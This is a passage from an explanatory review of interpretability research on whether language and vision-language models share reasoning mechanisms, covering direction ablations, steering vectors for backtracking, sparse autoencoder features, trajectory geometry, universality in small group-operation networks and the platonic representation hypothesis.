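Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected many errors on natural photographs. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% in Gemma-3-4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B, while random directions raised it only to 57% and 65%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each image, which inflates these scores, but the gains persisted when they chose it using a separate set of images.

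### Removing a visual direction from text-only reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether models use structure from visual training even when there is no picture. They first computed a direction that separates text from images:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

Here μ_text and μ_visual are the average vectors for text and for images, and the division gives v a length of 1. While the model worked on a text-only problem, they removed some or all of each activation's component along v:

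h ← h − α(h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the activation h extends along v, and α is the fraction of that component removed. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), setting α to 1 leaves (0, 4).

In the main spatial task, the model is given walking instructions and must answer whether they lead back to the starting point. In the main control task, it must evaluate boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)". Chameleon-7B is a 2024 model from Meta that represents text and images as tokens from one vocabulary. Removing the direction at layer 5 of this model lowered its accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised its accuracy on boolean expressions by 5.6 points.

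The researchers call this a double dissociation, but it is a single selective intervention, with no counterpart that harms boolean expressions and spares navigation.

Two controls show that the choice of direction matters. In the first, none of 101 random directions produced as large a gap as v did. But a random direction may do little damage because activations barely extend along it, so the researchers scaled 20 random directions so that each removed as much from the activations as v did. In this second test, which covered layers 0 to 7, the gap was 15.2 points for v and averaged −1.9 points for the random directions, none of which matched v.

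They repeated the experiment in ten models from six families. They varied how they found v and what share they removed, because the models take in images in different ways.

| Model | Source of the direction | Layers | Share removed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Table of token embeddings | 5 | 100% | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | Activations for text and photographs | 12–23 | 100% | 33.2 |
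| Emu3 | Activations for text and random image tokens | 0–7 | 50% | 20.8 |
| Liquid | Activations for text and random image tokens | 27 | 100% | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | Activations in the image-generation path | 21–27 | 50% | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Activations in the image-generation path | 22–28 | 70% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Activations for text and random pixels | 3 | 100% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Activations for text and random pixels | 0–8 | 100% | 30.0 |
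| Qwen3-VL-32B | Activations for text and photographs | 0–15 | 100% | 101.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Activations for text and random pixels | 6–18 | 100% | Not reported |

These gaps shouldn't be used to rank the models. For the Qwen models, the gap is the difference between the change in accuracy on questions about arrangements of coloured objects and the change on puzzles about who is lying. The 32B model's gap exceeds 100 points because its accuracy fell by 82 points on the object questions and rose by 19 on the lying puzzles.

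The researchers also had to try several directions in some models. In Chameleon-30B, seven attempts failed before the researchers passed real images through the model's own image tokenizer, and in Janus-Pro, the third direction they tried worked. Random controls make it unlikely that these successes are due to chance, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a model lacks such a direction. A model can also have more than one. In Chameleon-7B, a direction built from photographs was nearly at right angles to the original, and removing it also harmed performance on navigation far more than on boolean expressions.

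### How spatial is the effect?

The main result from Chameleon-7B is weaker than it looks. Navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored only 42% before the intervention and 14% after it. Scores this low suggest that the intervention changed which answers the model tended to give, or whether it gave one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the result. In another experiment that removed the same direction at the same layer, accuracy fell by only 13.2 points, from 47.2% to 34.0%.

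Perspective-taking questions, which describe a scene and ask where things are from another viewpoint, provide better evidence. Removing the direction from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy from 59% to 27% on an easier set and from 69% to 26% on a harder one, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The model still answered nearly every question, and removing random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Chameleon-7B couldn't answer these questions correctly even before the intervention.

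The same intervention barely affected navigation performance in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the 32B model, navigation performance improved by 39.3 points in one experiment and fell by 13.4 in another. If the direction represented space in general, we would expect the intervention to hurt navigation performance consistently.

Accuracy did fall on some tasks without spatial content. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B had to track the colours of several objects as someone repainted them. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 79% with three colour changes and from 96% to 44% with twelve. The number of updates can't explain the whole effect, because the perspective-taking questions involve no updates.

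In the 32B model, the effect spread to recalling the colours and materials of objects from a description that mentioned no locations. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29%, compared with 100% to 96% in the 8B model. The lying puzzles were still almost unaffected. The direction in the larger model may therefore help it represent described scenes in general, including which property belongs to which object.

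In BAGEL, removing the direction also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so the effect is probably not specific to spatial reasoning.

Even with these limits, the experiments count against the idea that all reasoning uses the same representations. Given only text, one model can depend on the direction v for some spatial tasks but not for some symbolic ones. But v is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tasks could share most of the others. They could also share attention heads or an algorithm, neither of which this experiment measures.

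### Did images put the structure there?

A direction that distinguishes text from images could arise without visual training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed directions found in multimodal models from text-only ones. Removing Chameleon's direction from the same layers in both models lowered navigation scores by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B but only 2.0 in LLaMA-7B. They conclude that multimodal training introduced the dependence on this direction.

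That comparison is weak because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, not from LLaMA's weights. Chameleon's vector may therefore mean nothing in LLaMA, which could depend on its own equivalent direction that nobody has looked for.

Qwen provides a better test because its developers built the VLMs from its language models. Removing a direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B produced a gap of 18.5 points. Removing a direction found in Qwen3-VL-8B from Qwen3-8B produced a gap of about 34 points, but also lowered accuracy by about 5 points on every task. Removing it from Qwen3-VL-8B itself produced a gap of 30 points without lowering accuracy on the control task. Part of the structure therefore existed before visual training, and visual training seems to have made it more selective. Since a model can learn this structure largely from text, "vision-shaped" is a doubtful name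 for it.

VLMs often reason better about spaces described in text than the language models they are built on. On the text-only benchmark in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1%, compared with 37.9% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute such gains to the images the VLMs saw in training, but the VLMs also received other training that the language models did not.

The effect also varies between models. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked models questions about written descriptions of simple layouts. Qwen3-8B answered 85.8% correctly. Of two VLMs built on it, InternVL3.5-8B scored 94.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.1%.

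Some of the gains may come from better binding and have little to do with space. When Buzeta and colleagues tested models on finding facts in long texts, a task with no spatial content, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. Text can also teach spatial skills directly. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), language models trained to turn descriptions into layouts of typed characters reasoned better about space even when they didn't draw, and the improvement carried over to three other benchmarks. The models needed no image encoder to learn this, although a layout of characters is a kind of picture.

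### One spatial code for text and images?

A VLM could still use the same code for locations it sees and locations it reads about. Song and colleagues came closest to testing this. They estimated location IDs in three VLMs from both pictures and descriptions of the same scenes. They then repeated the analysis of descriptions in the language model each VLM was built from. The descriptions listed the objects in either direction, so an ID for "left" could not simply mean "mentioned first".

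Information about location appeared in a similar order for both forms of input: first in the picture or description, then at the object words in the question, and finally at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The researchers swapped the IDs of the two objects at their words in the question and measured how often the answer flipped. The table shows the result at the most effective layer.

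| Input and model | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, VLM | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description, VLM | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, original language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random vectors of the same length had much weaker effects. The last row also supports the finding from Qwen's text-only models, because location IDs affected answers in language models that had not been through the VLMs' visual training.

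These results show that pictures and descriptions lead to the same kind of code, but they don't show that the vectors are the same. Song and colleagues estimated the IDs separately for each form of input and never inserted an ID from a picture into a description. The same layers could hold two codes that each have a direction for left and right but aren't interchangeable. The words "left" and "right" lie near the matching spatial IDs from pictures, which hints at a common code, but similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses one.

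*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes the kind of test that is missing for spatial reasoning. The researchers added emotion vectors derived from text at the image tokens while Qwen3-VL processed pictures. This made the model more likely to name the matching emotion, by almost as much as vectors derived from images did. Vectors from the two sources could have similar effects even when they pointed in quite different directions, so comparing their angles would have been misleading.

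An equivalent test for space would use IDs from pictures to swap two objects' locations in a described scene, then use IDs from descriptions to swap locations in a picture. If the answers flipped about as often as with IDs from the same form of input, and random vectors had little effect, the model would be able to use one code for both. Researchers should also vary how the pictures show locations. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), models found filled cells in a pictured grid much more accurately when the cells contained written symbols. A labeled picture might therefore share a code with text even if an unlabeled one does not.

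Zhang and colleagues tested the direction they removed only on text, so we also don't know whether it is related to location IDs. Removing it while a VLM answers the same spatial questions about pictures and descriptions would show whether both kinds of answer depend on it. Measuring the location IDs before and after would show whether the removal damages the IDs or the steps that use them.

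## Do written chains of thought show patterns common to all tasks?

Most circuit studies examine how a model produces a single token, such as "158" after "226 − 68 =". Current models usually write a chain of thought before answering, a series of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of tokens. Each token still takes one pass through the layers, but the model can read what it has already written, so the answer depends on many passes. A model could use different neurons for a sum and a syllogism but the same mechanism to set a subgoal, check a result or abandon a failing approach. Single-token studies cannot detect this kind of sharing.

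### The moves in a reasoning trace

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compared 171,485 written traces from 17 models with 54 solutions from people thinking aloud, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*. The problems ranged from mathematics to medical and political dilemmas. The researchers labelled parts of each trace using a set of 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing uncertainty or backtracking from a faulty approach.

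The same 28 elements could describe reasoning traces from every kind of problem, but the mix varied. Models used a fairly wide range of elements on well-structured problems. On open-ended ones, they mostly worked forward step by step and made simple plausibility checks, although they succeeded more often when they used more varied elements, such as reasoning backwards from the goal. The team also gave models instructions based on the patterns in successful traces. These raised accuracy by up to 60% on some dilemmas and case analyses, but some weaker models lost up to 70% of their accuracy on certain well-structured tasks.

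Other researchers have proposed shorter lists. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes "four habits" of effective reasoners: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Models that already had these habits gained more from reinforcement learning. Another study in the survey found that sentences about planning or uncertainty influenced the final answer most.

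Common patterns in written reasoning are weak evidence of a common internal mechanism. The 28 elements also describe the human solutions, although people don't have a transformer's attention heads. Models can also learn to write alike because developers often train them on traces from other models.

A step in a written chain of thought may not do what its wording suggests. According to Hu and colleagues, reflection in a trace mostly confirms the answer the model already had and rarely changes it. "Let me check" can therefore introduce a real check in one trace and a formality in another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, say it is unresolved whether written thoughts reflect the model's internal process. Researchers have to look at the activations behind similar steps to find out whether they have a common cause.

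### Steering a model to backtrack

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the residual stream that control particular reasoning moves. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which means that smaller models were trained on its traces. The three models solved 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic and causal reasoning, and GPT-4o labelled the moves in their traces.

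One task was a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. After considering a city without residential buildings, the trace continues with "Wait" and suggests something that displays cities, which GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. (The answer is a map.) For each type of move, the researchers calculated

u = (average activation during the move) − (average activation over all traces)

They rescaled the vector u and used attribution patching to choose the layer where it had the most effect. Adding u while the model solved 50 new tasks made the move more frequent, and subtracting it made the move less frequent. This worked for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. The vectors for different moves mostly pointed in different directions, although those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar.

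A single backtracking vector can therefore affect traces from a mixture of tasks, as we would expect if the tasks shared a backtracking mechanism. But each vector comes from averaging over all ten categories. If backtracking used one direction in spatial problems and another in verbal ones, the average would contain some of both and could work on both. To show that the direction is shared, the experiment would have to steer verbal problems with a vector calculated from spatial problems alone.

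The study also excluded deduction from the steering experiments, because deduction makes up about the same share of ordinary models' answers as of reasoning models' answers. Its results concern how a model manages its reasoning and provide little evidence about how it draws each conclusion.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found evidence that backtracking vectors do not work simply by making words such as "Wait" more likely. It used the logit lens to see which words the vectors favoured. Vectors calculated from a base model (the model before reasoning training) did not favour backtracking words, but they still made the reasoning model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did favour those words and were less effective. The effective vectors therefore seem to represent something that leads to backtracking, and the base model already had them.

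### Knowing how and knowing when

If base models already contain such directions, reasoning training may mainly teach them when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids from nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They first grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations, then trained one steering vector per category in the base model. The hybrid writes an answer as follows:

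1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of move comes next.
3. The researchers add that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

The table shows some of the results on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The last column shows what share of the gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed.

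| Reasoning model | Training | Base model's accuracy | Hybrid's accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
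| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but about 10% for the four distilled models. The successful hybrids needed steering on 5–12% of tokens. In two of them, choosing the category at random lowered the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids perform worse than the base model.

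Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. Other research that Hu and colleagues review partly supports the claim about reinforcement learning. In one study, base models given enough attempts at each problem solved as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but another study found that the trained model produced solutions the base model never did.

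However, the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which runs alongside it and marks every point where the two differ. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices there. There are too few vectors to contain the answers, so they must draw on the base model's abilities, but the reasoning model may use different ones. The poor results for distilled models could also mean that the search failed to find suitable vectors.

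All three tests were in mathematics, so the experiment cannot show whether a vector for checking a sum would also help a model check a legal argument. The categories also leaned towards mathematics, although the researchers found them using questions from many subjects, and several involved only numerical computation.

### Reasoning features

Steering experiments start from a list of moves or a small number of categories. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search more widely. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

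f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how active each feature is, σ sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The W matrices and b vectors are learned. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the features, so most features are zero at any one time. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes SAEs trained on DeepSeek-R1 itself. These SAEs contain features for backtracking and similar behaviours.

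In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. They compiled ten words that express things like doubt or a change of approach and are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in formal solutions. They gave high scores to features that were active near these words but rarely elsewhere, favoring those that responded to many of the ten. Of the 200 highest-scoring features, they judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

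Amplifying some of these features improved performance. In the best result on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the competition has only 30 questions, so this is a difference of four questions. The best gains on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were 2.2 and 4 percentage points. One feature lengthened the traces by up to 20.5%. When the researchers amplified each of the 46 features on MATH-500, only nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They used the best nine in the main experiments, so some of the gain on MATH-500 comes from that selection.

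None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text. About 60% appeared after the researchers adapted this SAE to both the reasoning model and its traces. This seems to contradict the claim that base models already have the necessary moves, but the models were Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, the same pair for which the hybrid closed none of the gap on GSM8K. Both results fit the view that distillation adds something new. The comparison can also miss features, since it missed about 40% of them even in the reasoning model.

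### Features for reasoning or features for its wording?

Galichin and colleagues chose their features by the words around them, so the features could simply respond to those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the penalty on activity makes this likely. In a simplified SAE, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero:

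z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

Here x is the coefficient before the penalty, z is what remains, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ/2 is 0.3 and a cue such as the word "wait" has a coefficient of 1 in a single direction, the SAE reduces that coefficient to 0.7. If the reasoning itself has the same total strength but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each coefficient is 0.1 and the SAE sets them all to zero.

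To test real SAEs, Ma and colleagues took several models and layers and selected, for each, the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, typically three in a 64-token passage. In their main experiments, this was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features.

A language model wrote counterexamples for the features that did not respond. One feature was active both on traces that planned an answer in steps and on directions for reaching a temple through the jungle, because both used wording like "first need to" and "then". When the language model paraphrased the original reasoning without such wording, the feature stayed inactive. The researchers examined 248 features in this way and judged that none represented reasoning.

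Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One explains how to pack china by wrapping each plate separately, and reasoning traces arguably break a job into parts in the same way. The researchers also allow that reasoning could be spread over many features. They tested Galichin and colleagues' SAE but selected features by a different method, so the result does not directly refute the interpretation of the original 46 features. It does show that a feature's activity on reasoning traces is not enough to identify it as a reasoning feature.

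*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a search for features that separate good reasoning from bad in Llama-3.1-8B. The features separated the two well, but mostly by whether the solution was complete. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A simple classifier using only word frequencies also told them apart fairly well.

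A smaller result from Ma and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether different tasks share features. They selected the top 100 features from difficult mathematics problems and, separately, the top 100 from general questions in many subjects. In two Gemma models, the two sets shared between 11 and 32 features, an intersection over union of 0.058 to 0.190. Random sets would share fewer than one. So some features recur across tasks, but the shared ones that the researchers examined responded to mathematical notation, formal phrasing or phrases about thinking.

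These experiments with steering vectors and features all used text, so they don't show whether a VLM that misreads a diagram and starts again uses the same direction as one that backtracks in a written proof.

### Different domains, different paths?

Another approach treats the activations over a whole trace as a path, with one point for each token or step. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 such paths from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in law, science, code and mathematics. One measure was the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation between problems. From the smaller model to the larger, this number fell from 501 to 274 in law and by about 20% in code, but it barely changed in science (237 to 235) and stayed at 501 in mathematics.

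Anderson interprets these differences as separate phases, in which legal reasoning "crystallises" as models grow, science and mathematics stay "liquid", and code forms a "lattice" of distinct strategies. But Anderson measured the number of directions and the degree of clustering from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they may describe how the model represents the questions rather than how it reasons. Each domain also had only one dataset, so a difference between law and science could come from comparing court opinions with multiple-choice questions.

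The figures should also be read cautiously. Code had only 164 problems, which can't vary in more than 163 directions, so its low score partly reflects the small sample. Three of the eight conditions scored exactly 501, which suggests that the calculation had a ceiling. If so, the true value for mathematics could have changed without changing its score.

Anderson also reports one pattern common to all four domains and both models. It measures whether consecutive steps along the path point the same way:

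C = average of cos(v_t, v_{t+1}), where v_t = h_{t+1} − h_t

Here h_t is the activation at token t. C was about −0.4 everywhere, so the path tends to zigzag. Anderson suggests that this comes from the transformer's design, but a simpler explanation is that consecutive tokens have rather different activations. If the activations were completely unrelated, C would be about −0.5, close to the measured value, because h_{t+1} is the end of one step and the start of the next, and so enters the two with opposite signs. Ordinary text would probably give a similar result, in which case the pattern is universal but has nothing to do with reasoning.

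### Logical form in the shape of the path

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, found a pattern more closely tied to logic. They wrote out the same logical arguments about different topics and in different languages, and recorded a model's representation y_t after each step t. They then compared three properties of the paths:

- position, or y_t itself
- velocity, the change y_t − y_{t−1} that each step produces
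- curvature, 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points on the path

Position mostly depended on the topic. Velocity and curvature depended more on the logical form, and were similar for two arguments with the same form even when the topics and languages were unrelated. Shuffling the steps sharply reduced the similarity in velocity and curvature, but the similarity in position remained. This pattern appeared in both Qwen and Llama models.

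This is evidence that a model represents a step of deduction in a partly similar way whatever the subject. But arguments with different logical forms had less similar paths, even on the same topic, so the result doesn't show one pattern for all reasoning. The models also read arguments prepared in advance, and they may represent a deduction differently when they produce it themselves. Some of the similarity could also come from wording, because arguments with the same form probably use equivalent words, such as "if" and "not", at the same steps.

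*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that the analysis is largely theoretical and limited to idealised logic. It instead uses the paths to distinguish correct from incorrect behaviour on ordinary benchmarks, which is a different question from whether two tasks have the same form. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) tested whether curvature stays stable as arguments get longer. It did in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, but it drifted in a Qwen model that reads from left to right. Nearly all models that write chains of thought read from left to right, so the pattern may be least reliable in the long traces where a common mechanism would matter most.

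## Do separately trained models arrive at the same mechanisms?

Finding a mechanism in Llama doesn't show that separately trained models use it too. Some patterns do recur across models, such as the division into four domains that Han and colleagues found in six language models. But related models can share mechanisms because of their common ancestry, as may be the case for the language models and VLMs in which Cui and colleagues found shared neurons.

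The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Researchers don't yet know whether it holds in its strong form, in which every network learns the same circuits, or only in its weak form, in which networks implement similar solutions differently.

### Networks that learn to combine shuffles

Testing this is difficult in large language models because nobody knows their full algorithms. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used small networks and a task with a complete mathematical description, combining elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can each be undone, where doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group. Given two shuffles, the network had to name the single shuffle with the same combined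 effect. The hours on a clock also form a group, in which combining means adding.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks solve the task by matrix multiplication:

1. The network converts the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab.

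On a clock with n hours, the matrices are rotations, and the score is

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

where k sets how many times the numbers 0 to n wind around the circle. For 5 + 9 on a 12-hour clock, the right answer is 2. With k = 1, it scores 2.00 and the wrong answer 3 scores 1.73, so the two are hard to separate. With k = 5, they score 2.00 and −1.73. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out, much as circles with different periods help Llama 3.1 8B to add.

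Each value of k gives a different set of matrices, and other groups also have several sets to choose from. Mathematicians call each set a representation, but this meaning is separate from the word's other use, for activations that stand for something in a model.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, using four different sets of random starting weights for each design. All the networks used the matrix algorithm, but with different sets of matrices. Across 50 further runs on the five-card group that differed only in their random start, the networks learned two of the six useful sets most often, three less often and one never. The number of sets and the order in which the networks learned them also varied, although a simple set that only tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even consistently came first. The researchers conclude that the results support weak universality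 and count against the strong form.

### A dispute over the algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards and described a different algorithm, in which neurons rule out possible answers. For example, one neuron might be active only if the combined shuffle does not send card 1 to position 5. With five cards and five positions, 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any shuffle.

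Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Each team had therefore described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together.

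To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The program based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time that exhaustive testing took. It guaranteed almost no accuracy for roughly half of the networks, and many of these turned out to deviate from the proposed mechanism. Researchers therefore have a verified explanation for only about half of the networks, even in this tiny setting.

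The dispute also showed that an intervention can appear to support an account that is false. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by altering the networks and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network in which that account could not be true, and the effects went in the same direction.

Research on modular addition, the clock task, followed a similar course. Earlier studies had found networks that seemed to use different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are all versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a whole number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder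 of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that the networks' algorithms may not be different after all.

Whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do. At the most abstract level, any two networks that add correctly share an algorithm, because both add. A claim of universality is informative only if its description of the algorithm rules out some other way of getting the right answers.

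### From small networks to language models

Individual neurons can recur in separately trained language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) trained five GPT-2 models from scratch and found "universal" neurons, whose activations were highly correlated across the models. These neurons appeared early in training, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models trained from different random starts learn the same feature directions up to a rotation. If so, comparing the directions without first rotating one model's activations would make the models look unrelated.

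Models with matching features can still have different circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found that both had circuitry for the same concepts, but in different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. Because it covered only two models, the comparison doesn't show whether the training data, model design or random initialization caused these differences.

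### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; images and captions correspond to those shadows.

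The hypothesis rests partly on the idea that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so broad training leaves less room for models to differ. Large models are also more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple ones. Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, such a network makes the similarity between a and b equal to

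log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If snow and skis occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 8, whether the network learns from pictures or words. But the two match only if every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, with no information lost. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions don't satisfy this condition.

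Vectors from two separate models can't be compared directly, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Researchers instead compare which items each model places close together. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k items closest to i in models A and B. The table shows a made-up example with k = 2, in which an image model receives five photographs and a language model receives their captions.

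| Item | Closest in the image model | Closest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, shark | 1 of 2 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Shark | Jellyfish, dog | Jellyfish, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Jellyfish | Shark, cat | Shark, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The score is 7/10, or 0.7. Unrelated models would average k / (n − 1), which is 0.5 for five items, so the score is only 0.2 above chance.

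Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones agreed more with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they measured what fraction of the 10 most similar items in one model were also among the 10 most similar in the other. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and more detailed captions increased the agreement. But the highest score was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance and a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

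### Coarse agreement at scale

With only 1,024 pictures, two models can share a nearest neighbour because no closer match is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the original items as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. For a photograph of a car, for instance, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

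Some decline is expected, because two models are less likely to choose the same ten items from a larger collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between text and images also stayed stable when k was always 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

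Missing details in the captions explain only part of the difference. Agreement improved with longer captions up to 100–250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between models of the same kind.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the predicted trend on 55 language models, including recent ones. Agreement with vision models still rose somewhat with scores on tests of language prediction and common sense. When models were compared by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off among the stronger ones.

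### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can appear more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Some measures give higher scores by chance when vectors have more dimensions, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then calculated

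calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score and τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is just 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which compares the similarities between all items, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation.

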